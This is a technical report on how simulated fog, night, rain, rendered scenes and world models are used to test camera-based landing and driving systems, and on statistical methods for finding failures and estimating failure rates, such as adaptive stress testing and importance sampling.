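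Many robustness studies grade fog from 1 to 5 with a standard image-corruption tool. Fauzan and Surya calculated that these grades correspond to visibilities between 55 and 110 m. They tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 1,000 everyday photographs with a typical scene depth of about 14 m. Accuracy fell halfway to chance only at visibilities of 12 to 16 m, so none of the five grades covered the range in which the models failed. Four of the five models remained confident even when they were no more accurate than chance. Fog's effect on an image depends on the ratio of distance to visibility. For a runway 2 km away, the comparable fog has a visibility of roughly 2 km, so the standard grades are of little use for judging a landing system.

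Lidar measures distance by timing the return of a laser pulse. The pulse crosses the fog twice, so the share of its light that survives is $e^{-2\beta d}$. In 50 m visibility, a camera receives 5% of the light from an object 50 m away, but a lidar receives only 0.25% of the echo it would get in clear air. Fog droplets also reflect some of the pulse. If their reflection is stronger than the object's echo, the lidar reports a false point close to the sensor.

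Fog barely affects automotive radar. The radar's wavelength is about 4 mm and fog droplets are at most 0.04 mm across, so Panwar and colleagues left their radar data unchanged. They found that adding radar to camera and lidar improved detection at every fog density, although the size of the improvement depends partly on their assumption that fog doesn't weaken the radar signal at all. Raindrops can be several millimetres across, so the same argument does not hold for heavy rain.

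A test of combined sensors also has to simulate the same fog for each sensor. If the camera images are generated for a visibility of 50 m and the lidar data for 200 m, the test covers a situation that doesn't exist.

Koschmieder's law assumes uniform fog in daylight, but real fog has banks and gaps. At night the scattered light comes from lamps, including the aircraft's own landing lights, so no single value of $A$ fits the whole image. Half of FogDrive's scenes are at night, and FogDrive applies the same law to them as to its daytime scenes.

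### Night, glare and rain

A camera pixel in effect counts photons, and the count fluctuates at random. If the average count is $N$, the typical fluctuation is $\sqrt N$, and the electronics add some read noise $\sigma_r$. The signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+\sigma_r^2}}$$

Suppose a pixel collects 10,000 photons by day and 10 by night, with a read noise of 3. Its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 100 to 2.3. Dividing the brightness of a daytime photograph by 1,000 gives the right average brightness but leaves the ratio at 100, so the simulated night image has far too little noise.

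A longer exposure collects more light and causes more blur. The virtual cameras in PASS, Zhu and colleagues' approach simulator, have about 17 pixels per degree. If the aircraft is rotating at 5° per second, the image smears by 0.4 pixels during a 5-millisecond exposure and by 4 pixels during a 50-millisecond one. A simulator that renders each frame at a single instant omits this trade-off.

Night also changes where the light comes from. For the construction-site dataset, a neural network turned day photographs into night ones by altering the illumination, colour balance, contrast and shadows. But a daytime photograph doesn't show which lamps will be on after dark or how bright they will be, and on a runway those lamps may be the only things the camera can see.

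Glare is hard to simulate for a related reason. A pixel that receives more light than it can record saturates, and any detail there is lost. Some of the light also scatters inside the lens and adds haze to other parts of the image. To reproduce this, a simulator needs the true brightness of the sun or its reflection, which an ordinary recording cuts off at its maximum value.

Distant rain looks like haze, nearby drops leave streaks whose length depends on the exposure time, and water on the ground adds reflections. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) combines ten layers of streaks at different depths with fog and wet surfaces, and controls them all with a single intensity setting. This prevents unrealistic combinations, such as a downpour over a dry road, but also excludes some real ones, such as a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped.

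Water on the lens can be the most damaging effect. A drop may sit in front of the same pixels for many frames, so it can cause the long runs of missed detections that calculations leave out when they assume independent errors. The drop's shape and movement depend on the lens coating, the airflow and any wiper, none of which is part of the scene outside.

### Rendering an approach in PASS

A game engine or flight simulator computes each image from 3D models of the surfaces, the light sources and the camera, which gives testers a lot of control over the scene. In PASS, from October 2026, one program generates the aircraft's path and the readings of its motion sensors. The game engine Unreal then moves two virtual cameras, mounted 1 m apart, along that path and records their images. The simulated airports include Los Angeles, Innsbruck in the Alps, and Mykonos, whose runway is only 30 m wide.

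The path is fixed, so a tester can fly the same approach in the morning, at noon, at dusk and in different weather. If the position estimate gets worse at dusk, the changed light is the reason. The tester can also add a flock of birds that hides some of the runway's edges and moves from frame to frame, while the aircraft's true path stays the same.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish a change in the world from a fault in the data about it. If a tester widens the runway in both the scene and the database, the result is another airport. Widening it only in the database creates a map fault, like the wrong runway width that caused errors in Daedalean's prototype in Florida. A tester can create a calibration fault in the same way, by changing only the recorded tilt of the camera. An error of 0.1° in that tilt shifts the expected position of everything in the image by about 1.7 pixels. Because all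 four runway corners shift together, checking whether they fit one another would not reveal the fault.

Rendering is weakest where nobody has modelled the relevant detail, such as rubber deposits on the touchdown zone or standing water. Small objects are also hard to render accurately. From 3 nautical miles, a runway 45 m wide covers about 8 pixels in a PASS image, and the way the engine blends fine detail into each pixel can change the edges that the perception software detects.

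Zhu and colleagues also score how closely the scenery resembles real approach footage. But they say that data from PASS do not establish certified performance for the lowest-visibility landings or replace validation on representative real flights.

Lane-detection results suggest that rendered scenes can come close to real ones on average. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), researchers trained lane detectors on either simulated or real roads and tested them on the other kind. The F1-score, which combines missed and false detections, dropped by only 2 to 5%. They caution that their simulated illusions may differ from real ones in texture, scale and lighting. A small average drop can also hide large losses in the few scenes that matter.

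### Adding weather to real recordings

Another option is to keep the real scenery and change only the weather. Applying Koschmieder's law then requires a distance for every pixel, which an ordinary recording doesn't contain. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) describes two common errors in earlier methods. Those that take distances from lidar often leave the far background clear, because the lidar doesn't reach it. Others give the fog a blue or green tint. The paper's program, Clear2Fog, estimates distance from the image and keeps the fog neutral in colour.

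People preferred the Clear2Fog images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons. Mohamed and Huang also trained detectors on the synthetic fog, then on real fog with the usual settings. These detectors did worse in real fog than ones trained on real fog alone, apparently because some of what they had learned suited only the synthetic images. With a tenfold higher learning rate in the second stage, they did better than the detectors trained on real fog alone, but by at most 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1.

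Simulated fog is difficult to compare directly with real fog because recordings of real fog rarely include a measured visibility, as *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points out. That study computes its fog from a distribution of droplet sizes and sets the visibility at 30, 50 or 75 m. To check the 75 m version, a developer would need real images from fog of known density, with the objects correctly labelled.

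The recording also fixes everything except the weather. The vehicle cannot take a different path, so these are open-loop tests. The other traffic behaves as it did on a clear day. Mohamed and Huang mention that there are usually fewer vehicles and pedestrians on the streets in fog, so adding fog to a busy clear-weather recording produces a scene with more traffic than usual for those conditions.

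*RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) learns the appearance of weather from real videos instead of using a formula. No one has matching videos of the same traffic in clear and bad weather, so the researchers make the pairs artificially. They take a real bad-weather video, generate a clear version, and train a network to turn the clear version back into the original. The network learns effects that a fog formula leaves out, such as tyre spray, moving wipers and reflections on wet roads. An early version, trained only on artificial clear videos, sometimes turned glare in real ones into unnatural precipitation. A later version of the network generated more realistic clear videos, which reduced the problem.

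Ning and colleagues measure how well the altered video preserves the original scene. They outline the lane markings, vehicles and pedestrians in both versions and compute how far the outlines overlap, with 1 as a perfect match. Additional training to preserve these objects raised the average from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the outlining software, which also makes errors in bad weather, but a developer still could not assume that labels from the original video fit the altered one. Changing as little as possible is not enough either, since the method that altered the scene's structure least got a realism score of 2.24 from an AI judge, against 4.99 for RealWeather.

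### Rebuilding a real place

A recording shows a place only from where the camera was. For a closed-loop test, the simulator must also produce the view from wherever the vehicle goes next. Neural rendering fits a neural network to photographs of a place, and the network can then compute the view from a new position. Gaussian splatting represents the place as millions of soft, coloured blobs in 3D space and adjusts them until the rendered images match the photographs. This method is fast enough to produce new views in real time.

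In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an indoor flight room from 430 phone photographs. They added red and blue spheres as targets and connected the reconstruction to a physics simulation of a drone. They then trained small neural networks to fly to a sphere and turn left or right depending on its colour. The best network handled the first target correctly in 96 of 100 simulated runs. Networks trained only in this simulation then flew a real drone, first in the same room and later outdoors on courses with several targets.

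This is good evidence that the images were realistic enough for training, but weaker evidence about failure rates, partly because the tests differed. A successful drone hovered 0.5 m from the target in simulation, but between 1 and 1.5 m away in reality, where the targets were cardboard disks. Quach and colleagues also warn that photorealism alone does not ensure transfer, since sensor noise, motors and other physical properties differ.

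The basic method keeps the lighting and shadows of the original photographs. A developer can add fog fairly easily because the reconstruction supplies the distances, but simulating night requires relighting the whole scene. Views far from the original camera positions are a more serious problem. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, says that images from purely reconstructive methods break down when the simulated route departs too far from the recorded one. Those are often the views that matter for a landing system, since Daedalean's recordings had gaps at the positions and angles that are dangerous to fly.

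### Waymo's world model

A world model is a generative AI model that produces sensor data for a scene and continues it as the vehicle acts. It can fill in views that no camera recorded, because it has learned from many other videos what such views usually look like. Waymo announced one on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images, in the form its vehicles record.

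Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change the car's own driving, for instance to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe the scene in words, including the weather and time of day. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, snow on a tropical street and an elephant, all situations its fleet has rarely or never met. The system can also convert ordinary dashcam video into camera and lidar data for a Waymo car.

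The announcement has many demonstration videos but no accuracy figures. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the company shared neither benchmark results nor independent evaluations. Waymo may have such results internally, but for some of the scenes it probably has no real recordings to compare with. Its cars have presumably never scanned a tornado, so the simulated lidar points are extrapolated from video and from scans of other things. Simulated fog, rain and snow are easier to check because researchers can record real examples. *Beyond the Camera* (2026) presents a world model that forecasts camera, thermal and lidar data together, and evaluates it on recordings from all three kinds of weather.

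### Where the data run out

World models are most reliable in conditions with plenty of recordings, where a developer could often test on the recordings themselves. Developers need generated data most for rare conditions, where the model has the fewest recordings to learn from.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) provides the clearest measurement so far of how world models handle near-collisions. The University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers used 100 dashcam videos of real crashes, giving two existing models, Vista and GEM, the view half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the rest, the car slowed or stopped despite the prescribed path, the gap to the other vehicle never closed, or the other vehicle swerved or vanished. The researchers attribute this to the training data, because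 standard driving datasets contain almost no crashes and nearly every dangerous moment in them ends safely. A tester who used such a model to see whether a perception failure leads to a crash would usually see no crash, whatever the perception system had done.

The same team trained a new model on a mixture of ordinary driving and real accident videos, and it generated the collision in 86% of the scenes. That makes it much better for finding failures, but still unsuitable for measuring how often they occur. The researchers drew about half of its training samples from the accident collection, a share not based on how often cars crash. On 50 collision-free clips from that collection, the new model generated a collision in 8%. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, none of the three models generated collisions in more than 1%. But real collisions are far rarer than one per hundred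 clips of a few seconds, so even a false-collision rate well below 1% would produce far more false collisions than real ones.

World models also get the odds wrong in ordinary traffic. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models the start of 200 recorded drives, had each model generate 16 continuations per drive, and measured quantities such as the distance to the car in front. If a model had the odds right, the real outcome would be like a seventeenth draw from the same distribution, so it would be the highest or lowest of the seventeen in 2/17 of cases, or 11.8%. The real outcome fell outside the generated range in 28% of cases for the best model and 61% for the worst. In one example, the car ahead braked in the recording but in none of the 16 continuations.

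Liu and colleagues conclude that a failure rate from a world model predicts the real one only if the model generates each future as often as it really happens. No single correction factor would fix a mismatch, because five of the models were clearly biased in the distance to the car ahead, some towards gaps that were too large and others towards gaps that were too small.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by using an encounter model built from recorded traffic to supply the movements and their frequencies, and using the world model only to produce the images. This works if the images match the prescribed movements. The Wisconsin researchers tested this in their model by prescribing new paths for other road users. In the generated videos, vehicles moved sideways by about 96% of the prescribed distance, and pedestrians by about 84%. At that rate, a pedestrian who was supposed to step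 2 m into the road would step about 1.7 m, and in a close encounter the 30 cm difference can determine whether the car hits them.

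## Finding failures in simulation and estimating their rate

Finding failures and measuring how often they occur need different methods. A search for failures concentrates its runs on conditions where failure is more likely, so the share of runs that fail can't be used as the failure rate. A representative sample of approaches can be used to estimate the rate, but it may contain no failures to study.

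### Searching for a violation

Falsification needs a requirement that gives a margin as well as a pass or a fail. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) contains a simple one. A neural network estimates a simulated aircraft's position from camera images while it taxis, and a conventional controller steers. Within ten seconds the aircraft must be no more than 1.5 m from the centreline, and it must then stay there. If $y(t)$ is its sideways distance from the centreline, the margin is

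$$m=\min_{t\ge 10\text{ s}}\big(1.5-|y(t)|\big)$$

An aircraft that strays at most 1.2 m after the first ten seconds has a margin of 0.3 m. One that strays 2 m has a margin of −0.5 m, and a negative margin is a violation.

The tester then decides which conditions may vary, such as the starting position or the time of day, and sets limits for each. An optimisation program runs the simulator, records the margin, and uses the results so far to choose conditions that are likely to reduce it. It repeats this until the margin turns negative or the budget runs out. The margin shows which safe runs came close to failing, which a pass or fail result would not.

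### The landing study in X-Plane

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* applies this approach to a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron landing at Ann Arbor, Michigan. It sets five requirements for the last 800 m before the runway.

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Forward speed | Between 2.6 m/s below and 5.1 m/s above 1.3 times the stall speed |
| Sideways speed | At most 1.5 m/s |
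| Descent rate | No climbing, and at most twice the rate for a 3° path |
| Sideways position | Inside a wedge that extends 2° to each side of the centreline |
| Height | Within about 0.7° of the 3° path, with some allowance for where the aircraft touches down |

The researchers checked these limits against recordings of two real flights, by an airliner and a small Cessna. Both flights broke the forward-speed requirement, and the airliner also broke the height requirement at the very end. The researchers suspected noisy data and noted that their limits were rough estimates. Some limits were very loose. The point of the wedge lies about 3 km beyond the start of the runway, so an aircraft crossing the start 100 m to one side would still meet the position requirement. Because a search can only find violations of the requirements as written, it would not report this as a position failure.

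In the first tests, the researchers bypassed the camera and gave the controller the aircraft's true position. A search tool called Breach then added errors to one quantity at a time, and the researchers widened the permitted errors until Breach found a violation. The system tolerated errors of up to 6.5 m in sideways position and 2.5° in heading. The camera's errors averaged only 0.28 m and 0.04°, and a landing that used the camera and began on the glide path met all five requirements. However, Breach had only five tries at each setting and never combined errors in several quantities, which weakens this evidence.

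The researchers also tried a 21 × 21 grid of starting positions, up to 10 m from the glide path sideways and vertically. With true positions, landings succeeded from offsets between −6 and 7 m sideways and between −9 and 8 m vertically. With the camera, those ranges shrank to −4 to 6 m and −7 to 6 m, which reduced the area by about 40%. Successes and failures were also mixed together at the edge of the safe region, because the camera's errors were hard to predict. Large sideways offsets tended to break the sideways-speed requirement, and large vertical offsets tended to break the descent-rate requirement. The vision software usually failed when the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the picture. An open-loop test on well-flown approaches would contain no such images. None of the tests included wind.

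Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, point out that search methods that follow the slope of the margin typically return a single counterexample, so they can miss other failures. They propose drawing many samples instead, in a way that favors severe and plausible failures.

### The most likely path to failure

Falsification can also produce failures that hardly ever happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driving system could avoid. Their method looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure:

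$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in E$$

The disturbance at step $t$, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's manoeuvre, is $x_t$, and the state of the simulation is $s_t$. The disturbance's probability density under the tester's model is $p$, and the set of failures is $E$. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and improves by trial and error. It receives a reward for causing a failure, a penalty that grows with the miss distance if the run ends safely, and $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$ at each step. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program favours the most likely of the failures it finds.

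Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, the airborne collision-avoidance system. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction, so one began to climb while below the other. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, they found 25 near mid-air collisions, some because all three aircraft had received conflicting instructions. The development team knew of that fault and was working on it. The simulated sensors were perfect, so these searches tested the avoidance logic, not perception.

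The 18% is the share of encounters in which the search found a near-collision. In ordinary simulations of a later ACAS X version, near-collisions occurred in about 1.7 of every 10,000 encounters, roughly a thousandth as often. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they don't prove the system is safe. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, warn that rewarding likely disturbances can teach the program to choose only ordinary ones and never reach a failure.

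Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on a camera-guided aircraft taxiing in X-Plane. In 400 random runs, the aircraft settled within about 1 m of the centreline. The researchers then altered the images, which the system shrinks to 8 × 16 grey pixels. At each step, the search chose the size of the change and the direction of the steering error, and a verification tool calculated the most harmful change of that size. Changing each pixel by up to 2.8% of the brightness range was enough to take the aircraft 10 m off the centreline in 26 seconds. The search found no failure at 2.7%. The likelihood in this study can rank the failures but does not give their probability, because it depends only on the size of a change, and a real skid mark or puddle would rarely match the most harmful pattern.

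Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck during highway cut-ins. They added random errors to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. Random testing caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all followed a similar pattern. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the least safe error sequences, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs (3%), but they were more varied and far more likely under the error model. In five of the nine, the truck could still have avoided the collision by braking within its limits, so engineers have something to fix. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs give an estimated failure rate below 0.15% for this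 manoeuvre and error model. The 94.6% and 3% figures are not estimates of that rate.

### Plain Monte Carlo

Monte Carlo simulation draws conditions at random, each as often as it occurs in real use, and counts failures. If $k$ of $N$ independent runs fail, the estimated rate is $\hat P=k/N$. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives its relative variance, whose square root is the relative standard error:

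$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{PN}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{PN}}$$

$PN$ is the expected number of failures, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the equivalent rule that estimating a rate of $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs, which is ten million runs for a rate of 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without a failure would put the rate below that level, so bounding a rate takes far fewer runs than measuring it.

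The 2,000 random truck simulations took 26 hours on one rented machine, or 47 seconds each. Ten million runs would take 15 years on one machine, or under a week on a thousand, and cost about $157,000 at the $1.20 an hour that Warner and colleagues quote. A large developer could afford that, but measuring a rate of 1 in ten million would cost a hundred times as much.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by over-testing dangerous conditions and then weighting the results. It starts from the sum over conditions, with exposure $w_c$ and failure probability $p_c$. If $q_c$ is the share of test runs in condition $c$, then

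$$P=\sum_c w_c\,p_c=\sum_c q_c\left(\frac{w_c}{q_c}\right)p_c$$

The right-hand side is an average over the test runs in which each failure counts as $w_c/q_c$ instead of 1. The estimate from $N$ runs is therefore

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{w_{c_i}}{q_{c_i}}\,F_i$$

where $c_i$ is the condition in run $i$, and $F_i$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. For continuous quantities such as distance, probability densities replace the shares. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q_c$ is above zero in every condition where real failures can occur.

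Ideally, a tester would sample only conditions that lead to failure, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the failure probability $P$, so a single run would give its exact value. But sampling this way requires already knowing which conditions cause failures and how common they are.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, estimated how often a neural network fails to detect runways. They varied the descent angle and the distance to the runway, rendered an image for each pair of values, and recorded whether the network missed the runway. They used the results to build a statistical model that predicts failures and takes very little computation to run. They chose each new test where the model was most uncertain, along its predicted boundary between success and failure,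 or among the most likely failures it predicted. They then used the model to estimate the failure rate. They report more accurate estimates from far fewer simulator runs, and say that the method was supplementing the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft. However, they varied only two conditions, and adding light, weather and runway markings would take many more runs.

### An estimate that looks too precise

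Suppose that visibility is below 500 m in 0.1% of real approaches, and a developer uses such conditions in half of 1,000 simulated ones.

| Visibility | Share of real approaches | Runs | Failures | Weight of each failure | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 m | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 | 0.02% |
| 500 m or more | 99.9% | 500 | 0 | 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 | 0 |

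The raw failure rate is 10%, and the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.02%. The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the weighted results, is about 0.002%, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.016% to 0.024%.

That interval is much too narrow. By the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 0.6% in normal visibility. Normal visibility accounts for nearly all real approaches, so the overall rate could also be about 0.6%, thirty times the estimate. The usual standard error leaves out this uncertainty because 500 identical results have no spread. A single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%. To bring the bound for normal visibility down to 0.02%, the developer would need about 15,000 failure-free runs in those conditions. The extra low-visibility runs measure the rate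 in low visibility well, but they don't replace testing in normal visibility.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that takes this risk into account. With confidence $1-\beta$,

$$P\le\hat P+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results and $W$ is the largest possible weight. In the example, the three terms at 95% confidence are 0.02%, 0.005% and 1.7%. The last term dominates because one unseen failure in normal visibility would carry a weight of almost 2.

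Dietrich and colleagues keep $W$ small by drawing a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the sample from normal use, so no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. They tested this on a simulated drone that had to stay within a height range. With a million runs, their upper bound on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling and a true rate of about 1.37%. The gain was small, and their model of where failures occur missed some of them.

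### A distribution that follows the situation

An approach or encounter unfolds over many steps, and the disturbance that matters depends on what has happened so far. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, therefore train a neural network to choose a new sampling distribution at every step. If $d$ is the real distribution of disturbances and $q$ the one used in the test, the weight of a run is

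$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d(x_t\mid s_t)}{q(x_t\mid s_t)}$$

For the F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system, the network learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft was due to pull up. This delayed the manoeuvre and caused more crashes.

Delecki and colleagues compared the method with plain Monte Carlo on four simulated systems, using ten trials of 50,000 runs for each. They estimated the true failure rates from ten million ordinary runs.

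| System | True failures per 100,000 runs | Average error, plain Monte Carlo | Average error, state-dependent method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced upright | 2.0 | 81% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5.9 | 28% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 18% |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 6.6 | 74% | 9% |

Plain Monte Carlo did badly because only one to three failures would be expected in 50,000 runs. For the F-16, it would need about 1.2 million runs to reach an average error of 9%. The "true" rates were estimated from only about 200 to 660 failures each, so they are uncertain by 4 to 7%, which may account for some of the new method's remaining error. The car and F-16 tests included sensing errors, but the collision-avoidance test assumed perfect perception.

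### Missed failure types and extreme weights

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. The cross-entropy method, an older method in the comparison, learned to push it only one way, so it sampled only one type of failure. Its estimates were about 54% too low on average but varied little between trials, so repeating the analysis would have made the result look more trustworthy. The same problem could occur with a landing system that fails in both fog and low sun if the search finds only the fog failures.

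Estimates can also be unreliable when the test distribution includes a type of failure but samples it too rarely. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of language models, explains that the few such failures that turn up then carry enormous weights. Long runs make this worse because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the real distribution is 5% more likely than the test distribution to produce each of 200 disturbances, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, about 17,000. Most sets of runs will include no such failure and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional set will include one and give an estimate that is far too high.

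### Simulators that do not repeat

A simulator may also give different results when nothing in the test has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that results in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, varied significantly between runs with the same initial conditions and sequence of events. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially inconsistent. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. The software under test can also cause variation. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) could not fully reproduce many failures of Baidu's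 Apollo driving software, mainly because Apollo behaved differently from run to run. The simulator also became slower and less responsive as the tests went on.

Simulators that don't repeat exactly are a serious problem for searches. Lee and colleagues' version of adaptive stress testing for simulators with a hidden internal state returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same random seeds, which works only if the same seeds always produce the same run. A search that runs each scenario once and keeps the worst results will also collect scenarios that failed by chance.

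Some variation between repeats is acceptable when estimating a failure rate. If a scenario fails in 3 of 10 repeats because the simulated wind differs, 30% is a reasonable estimate of $p_c$. If it fails because the computer was busy, the 30% reflects the test equipment rather than the vehicle, unless the vehicle's own computer has similar delays. Discarding inconsistent scenarios can do more harm than keeping them. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that gave inconsistent results, which is reasonable for its purpose of training a program to select tests. But if the true failure rate is 0.02%, the discarded tests could include every failure, since borderline scenarios are most likely to change outcome.

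*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running tests in two simulators and trusting the results more when they match. This filters out faults specific to one simulator, but two simulators that both render fog too thinly will give the same wrong result.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

All these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, and adjusting that estimate to reality requires real tests. Their confidence intervals cover only the random error from using a limited number of runs. Suppose that, in the visibility example, the system actually fails in 60% of low-visibility approaches rather than 20%, because the simulated fog is too thin. The true overall failure rate would then be at least 0.06%, well above the calculated interval of 0.016% to 0.024%. With a million runs instead of 1,000, the interval would shrink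 to about 0.0199% to 0.0201% but would still exclude the true rate. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an account of Dietrich and colleagues' method, states that the guarantee depends on a sufficiently realistic simulator and an appropriate distribution of operating conditions.

The truck study makes an assumption of this kind. Warner and colleagues used an error distribution that represents the worst performance the specification allows, rather than errors measured from a real sensor. They reasoned that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe. But their model draws an independent error at every step, and they found that the truck collided only when the errors leaned to the left. The chance that 50 independent errors all fall to the left is about 1 in $10^{15}$. A slightly misaligned camera could produce such a run on every trip, with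 each error well within the specified size.

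## Checking whether simulated sensor data resemble real data

A developer has to compare simulated data with real data to find faults in a simulator, such as fog that is too thin or sensor errors of the wrong kind. The table lists five ways to do this, ordered from the weakest evidence about a failure rate to the strongest.

| Check | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
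| People find the images alike | The rendering has no gross faults, such as shadows pointing the wrong way | Differences that people overlook but a network uses, such as pixel noise |
| The image features have similar distributions | The collection as a whole has roughly the right look and variety | Whether the perception system reacts to the images in the same way |
| The system makes similar errors on matched scenes | Engineers can study those errors in simulation | Whether rare, large errors match as well as common, small ones |
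| Conditions and software versions rank in the same order | The developer can choose between versions and decide where to test next | How large the differences are, and the failure rate itself |
| The system fails in the same cases at the same rate | The simulated failure rate is a fair estimate for the conditions compared | Other conditions, later software, and failures too rare to appear in the real tests |

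A simulator can pass a strong check without passing the weaker ones. Crude graphics may be good enough if they contain everything the perception system relies on. The last three checks apply to a particular perception system in a particular simulator, so a developer may have to repeat them after retraining the network.

The strongest check also needs the most real data, from flights or from track and road tests. Suppose a developer flies 300 approaches, simulates the same 300, and sees no failures in either set. By the rule of three, both failure rates are probably below 1%, but the real one could be 1 in 1,000 and the simulated one 1 in 100,000. The developer therefore has to compare milder errors, such as late detections, and assume that if simulation matches reality on those, it also matches on the rare failures.

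### Distances between image collections

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common measure when real and simulated images do not come in matching pairs. In *V2VCrafter* (2026), a study of generated street images, the calculation starts by passing every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs. The network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, usually 2,048 of them. FID then compares the averages and the spread of these features in the two collections:

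$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_R-\mu_S\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_R+\Sigma_S-2(\Sigma_R\Sigma_S)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the average features of the real and simulated images. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_R$ and $\Sigma_S$ describe how much the features vary and which ones vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_R-\mu_S)^2+(\sigma_R-\sigma_S)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. So the FID is above zero if the simulated images have the right average features but vary too little.

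FID is too high on average when there are few images. If two collections of $n$ images each come from the same source and all 2,048 features have a variance of 1, chance alone makes the first term about $2{,}048\times 2/n$, which is 41 for 100 images and 0.4 for 10,000. The covariance matrices are even harder to estimate, since each contains about 2.1 million separate numbers. More varied images also inflate the first term more, so comparing two simulators isn't entirely fair even with equal sample sizes.

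Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares images in pairs. It needs a function $k$ that gives the similarity of two images' features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(r,r')]+\mathbb{E}[k(s,s')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,s)]$$

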